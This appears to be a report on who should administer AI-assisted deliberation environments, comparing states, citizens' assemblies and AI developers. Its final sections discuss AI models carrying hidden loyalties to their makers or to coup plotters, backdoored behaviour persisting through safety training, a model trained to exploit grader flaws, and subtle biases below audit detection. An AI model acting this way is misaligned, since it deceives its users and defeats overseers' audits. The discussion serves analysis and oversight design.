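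Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of turning agents' opinions into one statement. The statements that agents most readily recognized as their own tended to be vague, while some agents did not recognize the more practical ones as theirs. Changing only the wording of the prompt greatly affected how practical a statement was. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) treats the collective will as inherently indeterminate, which implies that no single summary of a group's views is correct. Whoever writes the prompt therefore has some freedom to decide what the group has said.

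Having participants rate AI summaries of their opinions limits an administrator's freedom to misrepresent them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a study in which 4,500 people stated their own opinion and then rated an AI summary for representativeness, neutrality and other qualities. Publishing such ratings separately for each side of an issue would make it much harder for an administrator to hide a summary that misrepresented the minority.

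### The Chancellor Trap

Participants could have the final say over every AI-written statement and still have little control. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) distinguishes the formal right to decide from the practical capacity to govern, and illustrates the difference with three periods of Chinese imperial history. Whoever prepares the decisions can gain the capacity to govern while someone else keeps the formal right.

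| Period | How intermediaries gained power | AI counterpart | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | The chancellor punished officials who contradicted him | Models that learn to please their users | A required counter-argument to each output |
| Tang | Court eunuchs chose which reports reached the emperor first | Systems that rank documents and pass on only the top few | A record of what the system left out, and why |
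| Ming | Secretaries attached a draft reply to each document | Fluent drafts that are easier to approve than to check | A pause in which the approver must inspect the evidence or give reasons |

In the best-known episode, the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao showed the emperor a deer and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept silent, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted the last group, and after that nobody dared contradict him. The Tang eunuchs could influence the emperor's decisions without lying, by delaying reports. If a report of famine arrived after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect that decision. Under the Ming, the emperor could reject any draft, but then had to work out a reply himself, and there were too many documents for him to do that often.

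A reflection environment could recreate all three problems, with a filter that controls what arrives, an adviser that agrees too readily and a mediator that writes the drafts. AI systems could gain power in these roles without planning to, since people tend to hand over this work willingly when there is too much of it. Niu's remedies deliberately slow things down, which would be a bigger problem for a government office than for people who have set aside years to think.

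The history shows how the trap works but is weaker evidence of how common it is. Niu also examined ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 and found that, as a country's online public services improved, a public database became less likely to record any AI incident there. Niu acknowledges that either hidden failures or better administration would produce this pattern. The sample is also small, and the clearest result rests on only six countries. An administrator could learn more by occasionally inserting a draft that plainly misstates the group's view, counting how many people object, and then telling the group it was a test.

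### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

If people end up approving whatever AI proposes, it may be better to choose the AI carefully and let it decide. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for doing this with most high-stakes decisions, because AIs could eventually be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that these AIs should keep revising their values through moral argument, since locking in today's values would preserve the mistakes in them.

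On this view, keeping humans in charge would make decisions worse, just as a chess champion would play worse if an amateur could veto each move. People might also ignore good advice when they dislike it. If AIs concluded that the suffering of wild animals was a moral emergency, Bentham's Bulldog expects most people would not care much. To reassure those who fear strange conclusions, the essay suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AIs decide how to use more distant resources.

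The essay sets demanding conditions for the hand-off. There must be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. They must be good at philosophy, willing to change their values for good reasons but otherwise stable in them, and intelligent enough for the decisions they take on. They must also have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as those involved in running a company.

Whoever controls the AIs would control the reflection. Bentham's Bulldog recognizes that governments and companies might build AIs that serve their own interests, and proposes two remedies. One is to stop AIs that serve a single entity from gaining too much power, through regulation or an international project to build the AIs that will make the decisions. The other is to act only when leading models from several developers agree, while human and AI investigators check for collusion.

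Critics answer that an AI's good character does not protect it from people who can retrain it. A company could build a sincerely virtuous AI, wait until society had handed its decisions over to it, and then alter it. The company would gain control of all those decisions at once, which is harder to do in a society with many separate institutions. One could reply that an AI under a company's control would not meet the essay's conditions, but the tests would then have to detect unused power over the AI as well as any hidden loyalty the developer had built in.

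Requiring agreement between models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models each had a 10% chance of endorsing a bad plan, all three would endorse it one time in 1,000 if their mistakes were independent, but one time in ten if they always made the same mistakes. Low and colleagues found similarity among agents from different sources, which is a modest reason to worry that models would make the same mistakes.

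Checking whether an AI is good at philosophy raises Dai's problem again. Bentham's Bulldog suggests doing this by surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks. Whoever chose the philosophers or wrote the benchmark would influence which moral outlooks passed, and neither test would reveal a mistake that the testers also made.

The essay proposes making an early hand-off reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. This is a sensible precaution, but the Chancellor Trap suggests that people could keep the legal right to take back control after losing the ability to use it. After decades of relying on AIs, those entitled to call the convention might depend on the same AIs to tell them whether they needed one.

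## Environments run by the state

Whoever configures the filters, advisers and mediators in a reflection environment needs the authority to do so, and a government is the most obvious source. Four questions help compare a government with other administrators. Who controls the agenda, access and framing? What does the administrator stand to gain or lose from the result? Who can remove the administrator? Can participants leave, and how?

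A state can give a group's conclusions legal force, fund years of work without relying on donors, and punish outsiders who bribe, threaten or impersonate participants. A private club could try to block a hostile AI system, but a state could also prosecute its operator. Participants can challenge a state administrator in court, and voters can replace the government. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that elections, separated powers and individual rights stop any one institution from becoming dominant, and so may be the best protection against someone permanently locking in humanity's values.

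These safeguards are slow and imprecise, though. Voters weigh many issues in an election, so they are unlikely to remove a government for appointing a biased chair. An election can also bring in a government that interferes with a reflection its predecessor left alone. Twelve successive governments might administer a reflection that lasts 50 years. If each had an independent 5% chance of capturing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 46%.

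Two citizens' assemblies show how governments have handled these powers in practice.

| Question | British Columbia, 2004 | France, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the process? | The government set the question, and a chair and staff ran the programme | The president set the target, and a separate committee supervised the programme |
| What was at stake for the government? | The existing voting system had given it a huge majority | It would have to act on the proposals or explain why not |
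| Who could remove the government? | Voters, on the same day as the referendum on the result | Voters, at the 2022 elections |
| What exit did members have? | They were volunteers, but a new voting system would apply to them anyway | They were volunteers, but new laws would apply to them anyway |

### The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly

In the 1996 provincial election, the British Columbia Liberals won more votes than their main rival but fewer seats. They promised to have a citizens' assembly review the voting system if they came to power. In 2001 the same system gave them 77 of 79 seats with 58% of the vote. A proportional system would have given them about 46, so by the time they set up the assembly they had a strong interest in keeping the existing system.

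For *But Is It for Real?*, Lang (2007) followed the assembly for 18 months and interviewed about a third of its members. The government asked the assembly to study how votes become seats and decide whether the province should switch to another system. Any change it recommended would go to a binding referendum. The mandate covered nothing else, so the assembly could not act on calls at the public hearings to remove the Queen as head of state.

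Staff wrote to 200 randomly chosen voters in each of the 79 electoral districts, and about 7.5% expressed interest. At local meetings, staff then drew one man and one woman per district out of a hat. People who held elected office or paid party posts could not take part. The draw produced no Aboriginal members, so the chair added two seats and filled them by lot from the remaining Aboriginal candidates. Visible minorities made up 11% of the assembly, compared with 22% of the province.

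Jack Blaney, a former university president, chaired the assembly, and two political scientists wrote and taught its course on voting systems. An all-party committee of the legislature had to approve the senior staff, although a member of the governing party led it. The premier told the party's legislators to stay away from the assembly, and they did, except for ceremonies and some public hearings.

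The members spent six weekends learning, heard from the public at 50 hearings, and deliberated over six more weekends in the autumn. They agreed that they wanted local representation, proportional results and more choice for voters. Every small group ranked strong majority government, the main argument for the existing system, as the least important value.

Two voting systems met the members' criteria. Under the single transferable vote (STV), voters rank candidates in districts that elect several representatives. Mixed member proportional representation combines local representatives with others elected from party lists to offset disproportionate local results. The members worked on a version of each and chose STV by 123 votes to 31. The next day, 97% voted to recommend it to the public.

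### Where the staff had influence

*Agenda-setting in deliberative forums* (Lang, 2008) distinguishes agendas that leave out problems, agendas that leave out options, and procedures that favour some options over others. The British Columbia staff influenced both the options and the procedure.

The written mandate did not specify whether the assembly could recommend a larger legislature. Staff told members to keep to 79 seats and did not reopen the question when a few objected. This made MMP less attractive. With 32 party-list seats, for example, the 47 remaining districts would have been about two-thirds larger on average, in a province where two districts already covered more than 160,000 square kilometres each. Several members told Lang afterwards that the ruling had probably tilted the choice toward STV.

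Staff also suggested designing STV first because it would be easier, with about five decisions instead of 15 or 16 for MMP. The members finished the STV design in a weekend and went home pleased, then struggled with MMP and left it incomplete. Earlier in the year, small groups often had to report a shared list of preferences, so minority views tended to drop out before the full assembly heard them.

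At least 47 of the 154 voters, or about 31%, would have had to switch sides for MMP to win. The partisan moderators in Spada and Vreeland's classroom experiment shifted votes by about 20 points at most. The staff's choices may therefore have widened the margin without deciding the winner, unless a larger legislature would have made MMP a much better option.

Members also resisted some of the teaching. The lectures presented stable government as the chief virtue of the existing system, but members objected that stability lets a government impose unpopular policies between elections. Some facilitators dismissed this as a quibble over words, while Lang thought the members had a point. Several Canadian expert panels had recommended MMP, but members discounted the organized campaigners for it because they couldn't answer detailed questions about the system.

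Lang attributes this independence to a long process, many places to talk away from the main hall, and a division of labour in which staff ran the meetings and members decided the substance. Staff refused to say which system they preferred. That made it harder for members to defer to staff, but also makes it harder to check whether the result matched what staff wanted. An administrator could have staff record their preferences in sealed envelopes at the start and publish them after the final vote.

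Lang suggests that keeping politicians away may have made members more hostile to political parties, which STV tends to weaken, and left the proposal with few allies in the legislature. The government spent little on explaining the proposal to voters, on the grounds that it should stay neutral. In polls shortly before the May 2005 referendum, two-thirds of respondents knew little or nothing about it.

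STV won 57.3% of the vote and a majority in 77 of 79 districts, but the rules required 60%. Support fell to about 39% in a second referendum in 2009. So a government can leave a deliberation alone and still strongly influence whether its conclusion takes effect.

### The French convention and the promise of "no filter"

In April 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests, President Emmanuel Macron announced a Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. The mandate fixed this goal but gave members wide freedom in how to meet it.

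A governance committee supervised the work. Fourniau, in *Gouverner une assemblée citoyenne ?*, treats its independence from the government as something negotiators had to secure. According to CESE, the state advisory council that organized the convention, the committee's co-chairs were Thierry Pech of the think tank Terra Nova and Laurence Tubiana of the European Climate Foundation. Committee members can be independent of the government and still care about the result, and the head of a climate foundation presumably wants ambitious climate policy.

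Macron promised to submit the convention's proposals "without filter" to a referendum, a parliamentary vote or direct regulation. A CESE presentation applied this promise to the legislative and regulatory proposals in general. Pech and Pisani-Ferry (2020), in *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, describe it as covering the most fully developed proposals, which means someone must judge which ones those are. Vincent Gay, writing for the campaign group Attac, complained that the government had stayed vague about this throughout and that Macron openly intended to be the final filter.

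The convention delivered its 149 proposals in June 2020, after more than eight months of work (CESE, 2020). Macron accepted 146. Xony's *Emmanuel Macron on Convention Citoyenne* lists the three he rejected: a constitutional amendment on the environment, a 4% tax on dividends and a speed limit of 110 km/h.

The government could accept a proposal and still change it considerably. The convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021), the convention's own website, notes that the bill made environmental labels on products conditional on an assessment of trials, without specifying whether these were the trials already under way.

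A few of the climate convention's measures went into the 2021 finance law and others into the economic recovery plan, according to an Assemblée nationale committee record. But Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* lists 12 that were missing from the finance bill even though the government counted them as partly or fully carried out. One was a proposal to promote compostable packaging. The government responded with €80 million to help local authorities meet their organic waste obligations, which is at best a related policy.

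Elected legislators may have good reasons to reject or amend what 150 people propose. A promise to submit the proposals unaltered is narrower than a promise to enact them, and easier to check. Parliament could have voted first on the convention's own wording and then on the government's version, so that everyone could see who had changed what.

### Narrow agendas, open agendas and co-option

British Columbia's narrow question produced one recommendation, which the government could not adopt in part, while France's open question produced 149 for the government to choose from. Organizers disagree about which approach is better. *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, by Pfeffer, draws on interviews with 14 people who had commissioned, run, advised or studied climate assemblies. Those who wanted to help a willing government act tended to favour narrow agendas that fit upcoming decisions,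 while those who wanted to challenge an unwilling one tended to favour open agendas, which let citizens question the government's assumptions.

Open agendas can reduce an assembly's influence. Pfeffer cites research on the UK's climate assembly, where officials doubted that members had time to consider so many topics properly. But narrow agendas can build in assumptions that participants don't share. The 14 experts interviewed were all recruited from one professional network, and only two mainly took the challenging view, so the interviews are better evidence of how organizers think than of which agendas work.

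Asking participants in moral reflection "How can farms treat animals better?" would produce usable answers, but the question assumes that animal farming will continue. The broader question "What do we owe animals?" assumes much less, but whoever turns the answer into policy then gains the power over the outcome that the agenda setter gave up.

Elstub and Khoban review, in *Citizens’ assemblies*, the charge that authorities co-opt assemblies to give a democratic appearance to decisions they have already made. An authority can cherry-pick the recommendations it likes. It can also retro-fit, presenting its existing plans as a response to the assembly. Suppose a government adopts 40 of an assembly's 100 recommendations but had already planned 35 of those 40. The assembly appears to have decided 40 things but changed at most five. A government could show the difference by publishing its plans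 before the assembly meets.

Binding commitments help, but they vary in strength. The mayor of Gdańsk in Poland promised to adopt any recommendation with more than 80% support, but this depends on the mayor keeping the promise. Elstub and Khoban cite the French convention as a case where a prior commitment did not lead to implementation. Ireland's assemblies led to changes in the law on abortion and same-sex marriage, but most of their other recommendations led to no change. Elstub and Khoban think such problems are serious but manageable if the law gives assemblies a defined place alongside other institutions.

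### Why weak and strong states are both open to capture

The political theorist Samuel Bagg thinks that responding to these cases by keeping the state out would make things worse. *Fighting Power with Power* (Bagg 2021) defines state capture as making public power serve a faction or private interest at the public's expense. If the state does too little, wealthy people and companies accumulate enough power to take it over. If it controls too much, its opponents have no independent base for resisting the people in charge. A government that ignored AI persuasion would leave a reflection environment exposed to the companies selling such persuasion, while one that owned every AI system could decide what everyone inside heard.

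Less state involvement does not always mean less capture. Bagg gives the example of health care in the United States, where the government regulates a largely private system through rules that insurers and doctors helped to shape, and few voters can tell who is responsible for the results. When a government provides care directly, people notice if it gets worse and know whom to blame. The example does not test the argument, and Bagg does not claim that public provision is always safer.

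Bagg recommends limiting officials' discretion, giving private interests fewer ways to influence them, and reducing those interests' capacity for capture. The last column below shows what this might look like in a reflection environment.

| Bagg's approach | Example from government | Possible use in a reflection environment |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, public rules | A fixed limit on the size of banks | Equal speaking time, with no exceptions for staff to grant |
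| Built-in opposition | Pay the costs of outsiders who successfully challenge a regulator | Pay critics to contest the administrator's briefings |
| Less concentrated private power | Strict enforcement of competition law | Stop any one company from supplying all the AI advisers |
| Citizen oversight | A jury chosen by lot reviews a large defence contract | A jury chosen by lot reviews each expulsion |

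Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that randomly chosen citizens should not write laws, because the more open-ended a task is, the more power it gives to those who set the agenda and run the discussion. Newcomers need years to master legislation, and by then they have careers and allies. Shorter terms make them depend on facilitators, and splitting the work into single issues lets the organizers decide which issues matter most. Ordinary people are better placed to answer a narrow question, such as whether an official broke a clear rule, after hearing both sides. *Constituency juries* similarly proposes letting citizens chosen by lot sanction their elected representative.

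*Bagg* (2022), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing officials by lot, calls this restricted role elitist. British Columbia's citizens' assembly gives that criticism some support, since its members designed a voting system in a year and rejected the one experts usually favour. But they had a defined question and a short list of options. Working out what is valuable is far more open-ended, so by Bagg's reasoning it would leave participants unusually dependent on the administrator.

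An oversight jury couldn't easily judge whether an administrator's choice of topics served the public interest, because participants in moral reflection are there to work out what that interest is. It could more easily judge whether the administrator had broken its own published rules.

### Hanson's objection to a long reflection

Citizens' assemblies leave the rest of society free to carry on, but in the long reflection everyone would be asked to hold off from irreversible steps, perhaps for centuries. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2021 Overcoming Bias post, *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, that this would take a dangerous degree of central control. He points out that most irreversible change comes from many small choices that add up over decades, such as where people live, what they buy and which technologies they adopt. Preventing it would require a world government far more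 intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics.

Hanson also doubts that such a regime would end. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values might come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, such as 90% agreement, 11% of the population could keep it going forever.

Goldstein and Salib add an economic version of the objection. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. A 200-year reflection that was supposed to come before radical change would therefore have to block even modest growth. Goldstein and Salib also ask what the reflection's proponents want to add if they mean the debate that liberal societies already have.

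Toby Ord, in a passage Hanson quotes, expects humanity to need only the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. That answers the objection that preventing extinction would require a world government. It is less convincing for the reflection itself, which is also meant to delay changes many people might want for themselves, such as radical changes to human biology.

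Defenders can also say that reflection only requires banning changes that nobody could ever reverse, not those that would be hard to undo. Hanson answers that almost nothing short of extinction is irreversible in that strict sense. If the ban covered more than that, someone would have to decide which changes are too hard to undo, and making that decision would give them a great deal of power.

Some defenders accept that a long reflection could become oppressive but believe that alternatives such as extinction or a future shaped entirely by competition would be worse. This is a reason to accept some risk of a permanent regime, but the risk is still worth reducing. A reflection could expire automatically unless a large majority renewed it, so that a small group could no longer prolong it by veto. However, a known deadline strengthens whoever controls the agenda.

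MacAskill (2026) suggests in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that the arrangements that put society on a good path should be stable enough to be hard to overturn. That stability would also protect a captured administrator.

A government could avoid most of Hanson's objection by running a small environment while the rest of the world carried on, much as British Columbia did. Participants could leave, and nobody outside would have to wait for them. But the participants might reach their conclusions after others had made the decisions that mattered.

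## Environments run by AI developers

A government's reflection environment might finish too late to influence important decisions. An AI developer could start sooner, because it needs no legislation and its chatbots already discuss moral questions with the public.

At first, a developer might also be the only administrator able to protect participants. Christiano argues that an AI can detect manipulation, assuming it is as capable as the AI attempting the manipulation. A developer has its newest model before anyone outside the company does, so for a time it could have the only adequate defence. It also knows how it trained the model, can examine the model's internal workings and can rerun a conversation under different settings. Developers can also afford a long project. The AI developer Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed for a stock market listing, according to Mowshowitz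 (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

A developer that ran an environment alone would control the agenda, access and framing through a single product. It would train the AI adviser, write the adviser's standing instructions, filter incoming messages and keep the records. The developer's directors and shareholders could remove the people in charge, but participants could not.

Participants could switch to another company's AI more easily than citizens can leave a state. Switching only helps if a comparable AI exists and they can take their notes and past conversations with them. The case for a developer running the environment is strongest when it has the only adequate defence against outside persuaders, but then anyone who leaves loses that protection.

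The developer's interest in the outcome is the main problem. Participants might conclude that AI systems deserve moral consideration, that people shouldn't confide in chatbots, or that companies should stop building more capable AI. Any of these conclusions could cost a developer money. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz reads the filing as putting self-improving AI at the core of the business plan. People with that much at stake can sincerely find the arguments for slowing down weak, so a developer could capture an environment without dishonesty or outside pressure.

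### Asking the public how AI should behave

Three developers have run large exercises to learn what the public wants from AI. All three exercises involved decisions that a protected environment for moral reflection would also require, though none of them was such an environment.

| | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | From 257 to more than 6,300 people per forum |
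| Who set the questions? | The researchers, who wrote 21 starting statements | OpenAI, which picked the prompts and responses | Meta, in partnership with Stanford |
| What did participants do? | Voted on statements and added their own | Ranked AI responses and gave reasons | Read briefings, held discussions and answered surveys |
| Who could reject the result? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |

**Anthropic.** Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a set of written principles that an AI uses to judge answers during training. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe an attempt to base one on public input. The researchers, from Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, sought a sample that matched US adults by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot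 without this filter had produced poor data. They then turned the participants' statements into a constitution in four steps:

1. They removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which reduced 1,127 submissions to 275.
2. Software called Polis sorted participants into two groups with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other.
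3. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023).

The scoring formula protects the smaller group. If 99% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.69 and misses the cut-off of about 0.72. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and is included, even though the first statement has more support overall (about 89%). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", which is only partly right, since either group could keep a statement out. But the formula doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups, as vegetarians might be.

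The researchers also settled some moral questions on technical grounds. They matched the length of Anthropic's constitution so that training was more likely to work, and that length determined how many public ideas they could keep. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. But whether an AI should report crimes is a serious moral question, and a developer has an interest in the answer.

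The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public version showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the two models had similar language and maths scores. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

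Participants did not vote on the finished document, and Anthropic was free to ignore it. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

**OpenAI.** OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains how the company compared these rules with public opinion. Participants each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, but did not review the Model Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time.

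That figure probably counts the pairs of responses that people and the ranking model put in the same order. If so, it is less impressive, because chance alone would produce 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

OpenAI used an AI system and a researcher to turn disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were less willing to change higher-level rules. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants.

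Some reasons for overruling participants were good. The reviewers considered whether a permissive rule would let someone run political persuasion on a mass scale, which participants had little cause to do because they judged individual responses. But a company could use the same power to protect its business, and outsiders might not be able to tell when it had. OpenAI published the participants' input, which at least lets others check how the company interpreted it.

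Meta's community forums come closest to real deliberation. Meta runs them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, using the same platform as the automated groups in Finland. Participants read briefings, talk in groups of 8 to 10, question experts, and complete surveys before and after. Stanford helps recruit them and publishes the results. For the 2023 forum on chatbots, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) also compared participants with a control group, which helps separate the forum's effect from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway.

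These are useful safeguards, but Meta tends to word its questions as if its products are coming. At the 2024 forum it asked, "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?", which leaves little room to answer that they shouldn't. At a 2025 forum on wearable devices, it asked how expectations of privacy would evolve as the devices became more common, although it also asked who should decide the rules.

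The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants in 2024 favoured AI agents that remember past conversations and respond to emotional cues. Both features could keep people using a chatbot for longer. But the participants may sincerely have wanted them, especially since they also asked for transparency and user controls. Asking participants whether companies should personalize AI agents at all would be a better test of capture.

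People in the 2023 forum became more receptive to chatbots as they discussed them. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* suggested that advertisers could benefit from teaching consumers about the technology. People can have good reason to like a product more after learning about it, but this effect would also give a company that wanted approval a motive to run such forums.

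Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the forum with influencing chatbot memory, notices to users and a more neutral default experience. The account doesn't separate what participants changed from what Meta would have done anyway, and it lists no findings that Meta rejected. Readers could see what participants changed if Meta published its plans before each forum, just as governments could publish theirs before convening assemblies.

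In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and three other companies took part in a joint forum on AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that academics and nonprofits checked the briefings for balance. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, favoured agents for low-risk tasks but wanted safeguards, such as the user's final approval, for medical and financial ones. Involving six companies makes it harder for any one of them to tilt the questions toward its own products. But all six presumably want people to use AI agents, so the joint format does little to counter assumptions they share.

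### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought he would run the company badly. A public benefit corporation, he says, could have considered more than the price. But experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

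Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says its board chose the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust holds a special class of stock that initially let it elect one of five directors, and later a majority.

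In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the four resigned the next month and that the Trust had still not filled the seat in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Anthropic's chief executive, who could break ties. So the Trust lost its working majority within weeks, though no one had changed the rules.

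In August a trustee left to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). This may not be improper, but if trustees can expect the company to offer them senior jobs, they have a reason to stay on good terms with it even though they own no shares. By October, only one of the original five trustees remained.

Outsiders don't know exactly what the Trust can do, because its governing agreement was still secret in early October. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block major decisions. Anthropic's earlier description mentions only a right to be notified of certain actions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the stock market filing gives the trustees no authority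 over daily management or strategy. If Anthropic ran a reflection environment, the Trust probably couldn't order the company to correct a biased briefing, but could replace directors who tolerated one.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the Trust can elect a majority of directors, but the seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. When Anthropic created the Trust, it allowed large supermajorities of shareholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a failsafe, since the Trust was an experiment. The failsafe offers protection if the trustees go wrong, but it weakens the Trust in a dispute where the founders, employees and investors are on the same side.

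The Trust's best-known acts so far are appointments. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told AP that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly, and there is no public record of the Trust forcing Anthropic to accept such a cost.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has a longer record, since it began taking cases in 2020, but Meta set it up to review decisions about posts and accounts, not the values of AI models. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose other members. It paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board and promised another $150 million in 2022, but the board will eventually need more money from Meta.

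Meta has promised to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but the board's policy recommendations are not binding. In 2021 the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that the company's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. Facebook then limited the suspension to two years. The company had also refused to answer some of the board's questions, including how Facebook's design had affected the visibility of Trump's posts.

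In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, and it relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. Meta's Oversight Board later criticized the company for acting hastily and departing from its usual procedure. A similar board for a reflection environment could reverse an unfair expulsion, but the developer could still rewrite the rules on who gets expelled.

An overseer with the power to dismiss a developer's leader may be unable to enforce the dismissal. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors behind the dismissal lost their seats. An overseer who tried to take a popular environment away from its developer might meet the same resistance from staff and participants.

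### Published rules on manipulation and power

Developers also try to train their models to refuse harmful uses of power. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. It should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's request, and should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it advises people. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and OpenAI promises in it not to let its models be used for large-scale manipulation or to erode civic participation.

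An adviser that followed these rules would not lie to protect its maker. Publishing the rules also helps, because users can point to a specific rule when a model breaks it. But the rules leave an adviser much freedom to choose which topic comes first or which of two fair summaries to use. They also may not apply to the adviser, since Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company trains some specialized models that don't fully fit it. A developer might well use a specialized model as an adviser for moral reflection.

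Anthropic can also amend the constitution and retrain Claude. A model's refusal therefore protects people better against a customer or a rogue employee than against a decision by the whole company. And training doesn't always produce the behaviour a developer wants, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra.

### Hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty if it secretly favours a particular person or organization while appearing to serve its users. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, who could refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader could remove that restraint, and might pass their loyalty on to the systems they help build. The report also warns about openly loyal AI and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems. A developer is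 well placed to acquire all three advantages.

An adviser could capture a reflection environment with a much weaker bias than a coup would require. Suppose that 50% of participants would support strict limits on AI companies after talking to a neutral adviser, but only 48% would after talking to one that favours its maker. No participant could notice this from their own conversations. Even an auditor who knew the 50% figure would need results from about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The bias could also appear only on rare topics, which would make it even harder to find.

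Safety training may not remove such behaviour. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared, and found that the misbehaviour persisted through standard safety training.

Audits can work if auditors have enough access. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams audit it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and didn't find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in the system that graded the model's answers, so the experiment didn't test whether auditors could detect loyalty to a person or company. Outside auditors would also depend on the developer for access to the model's internal workings and training data, and a dishonest developer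 could give them incomplete data.

A model may favour its maker even if nobody intended it to. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said that Grok had information about which company built it and ran the searches to match that company's views. xAI then changed the model's instructions. Users noticed the behaviour because Grok displayed its searches. The same bias would have been harder to notice if it had come from training, because Grok could have given Musk's opinions without searching for them.

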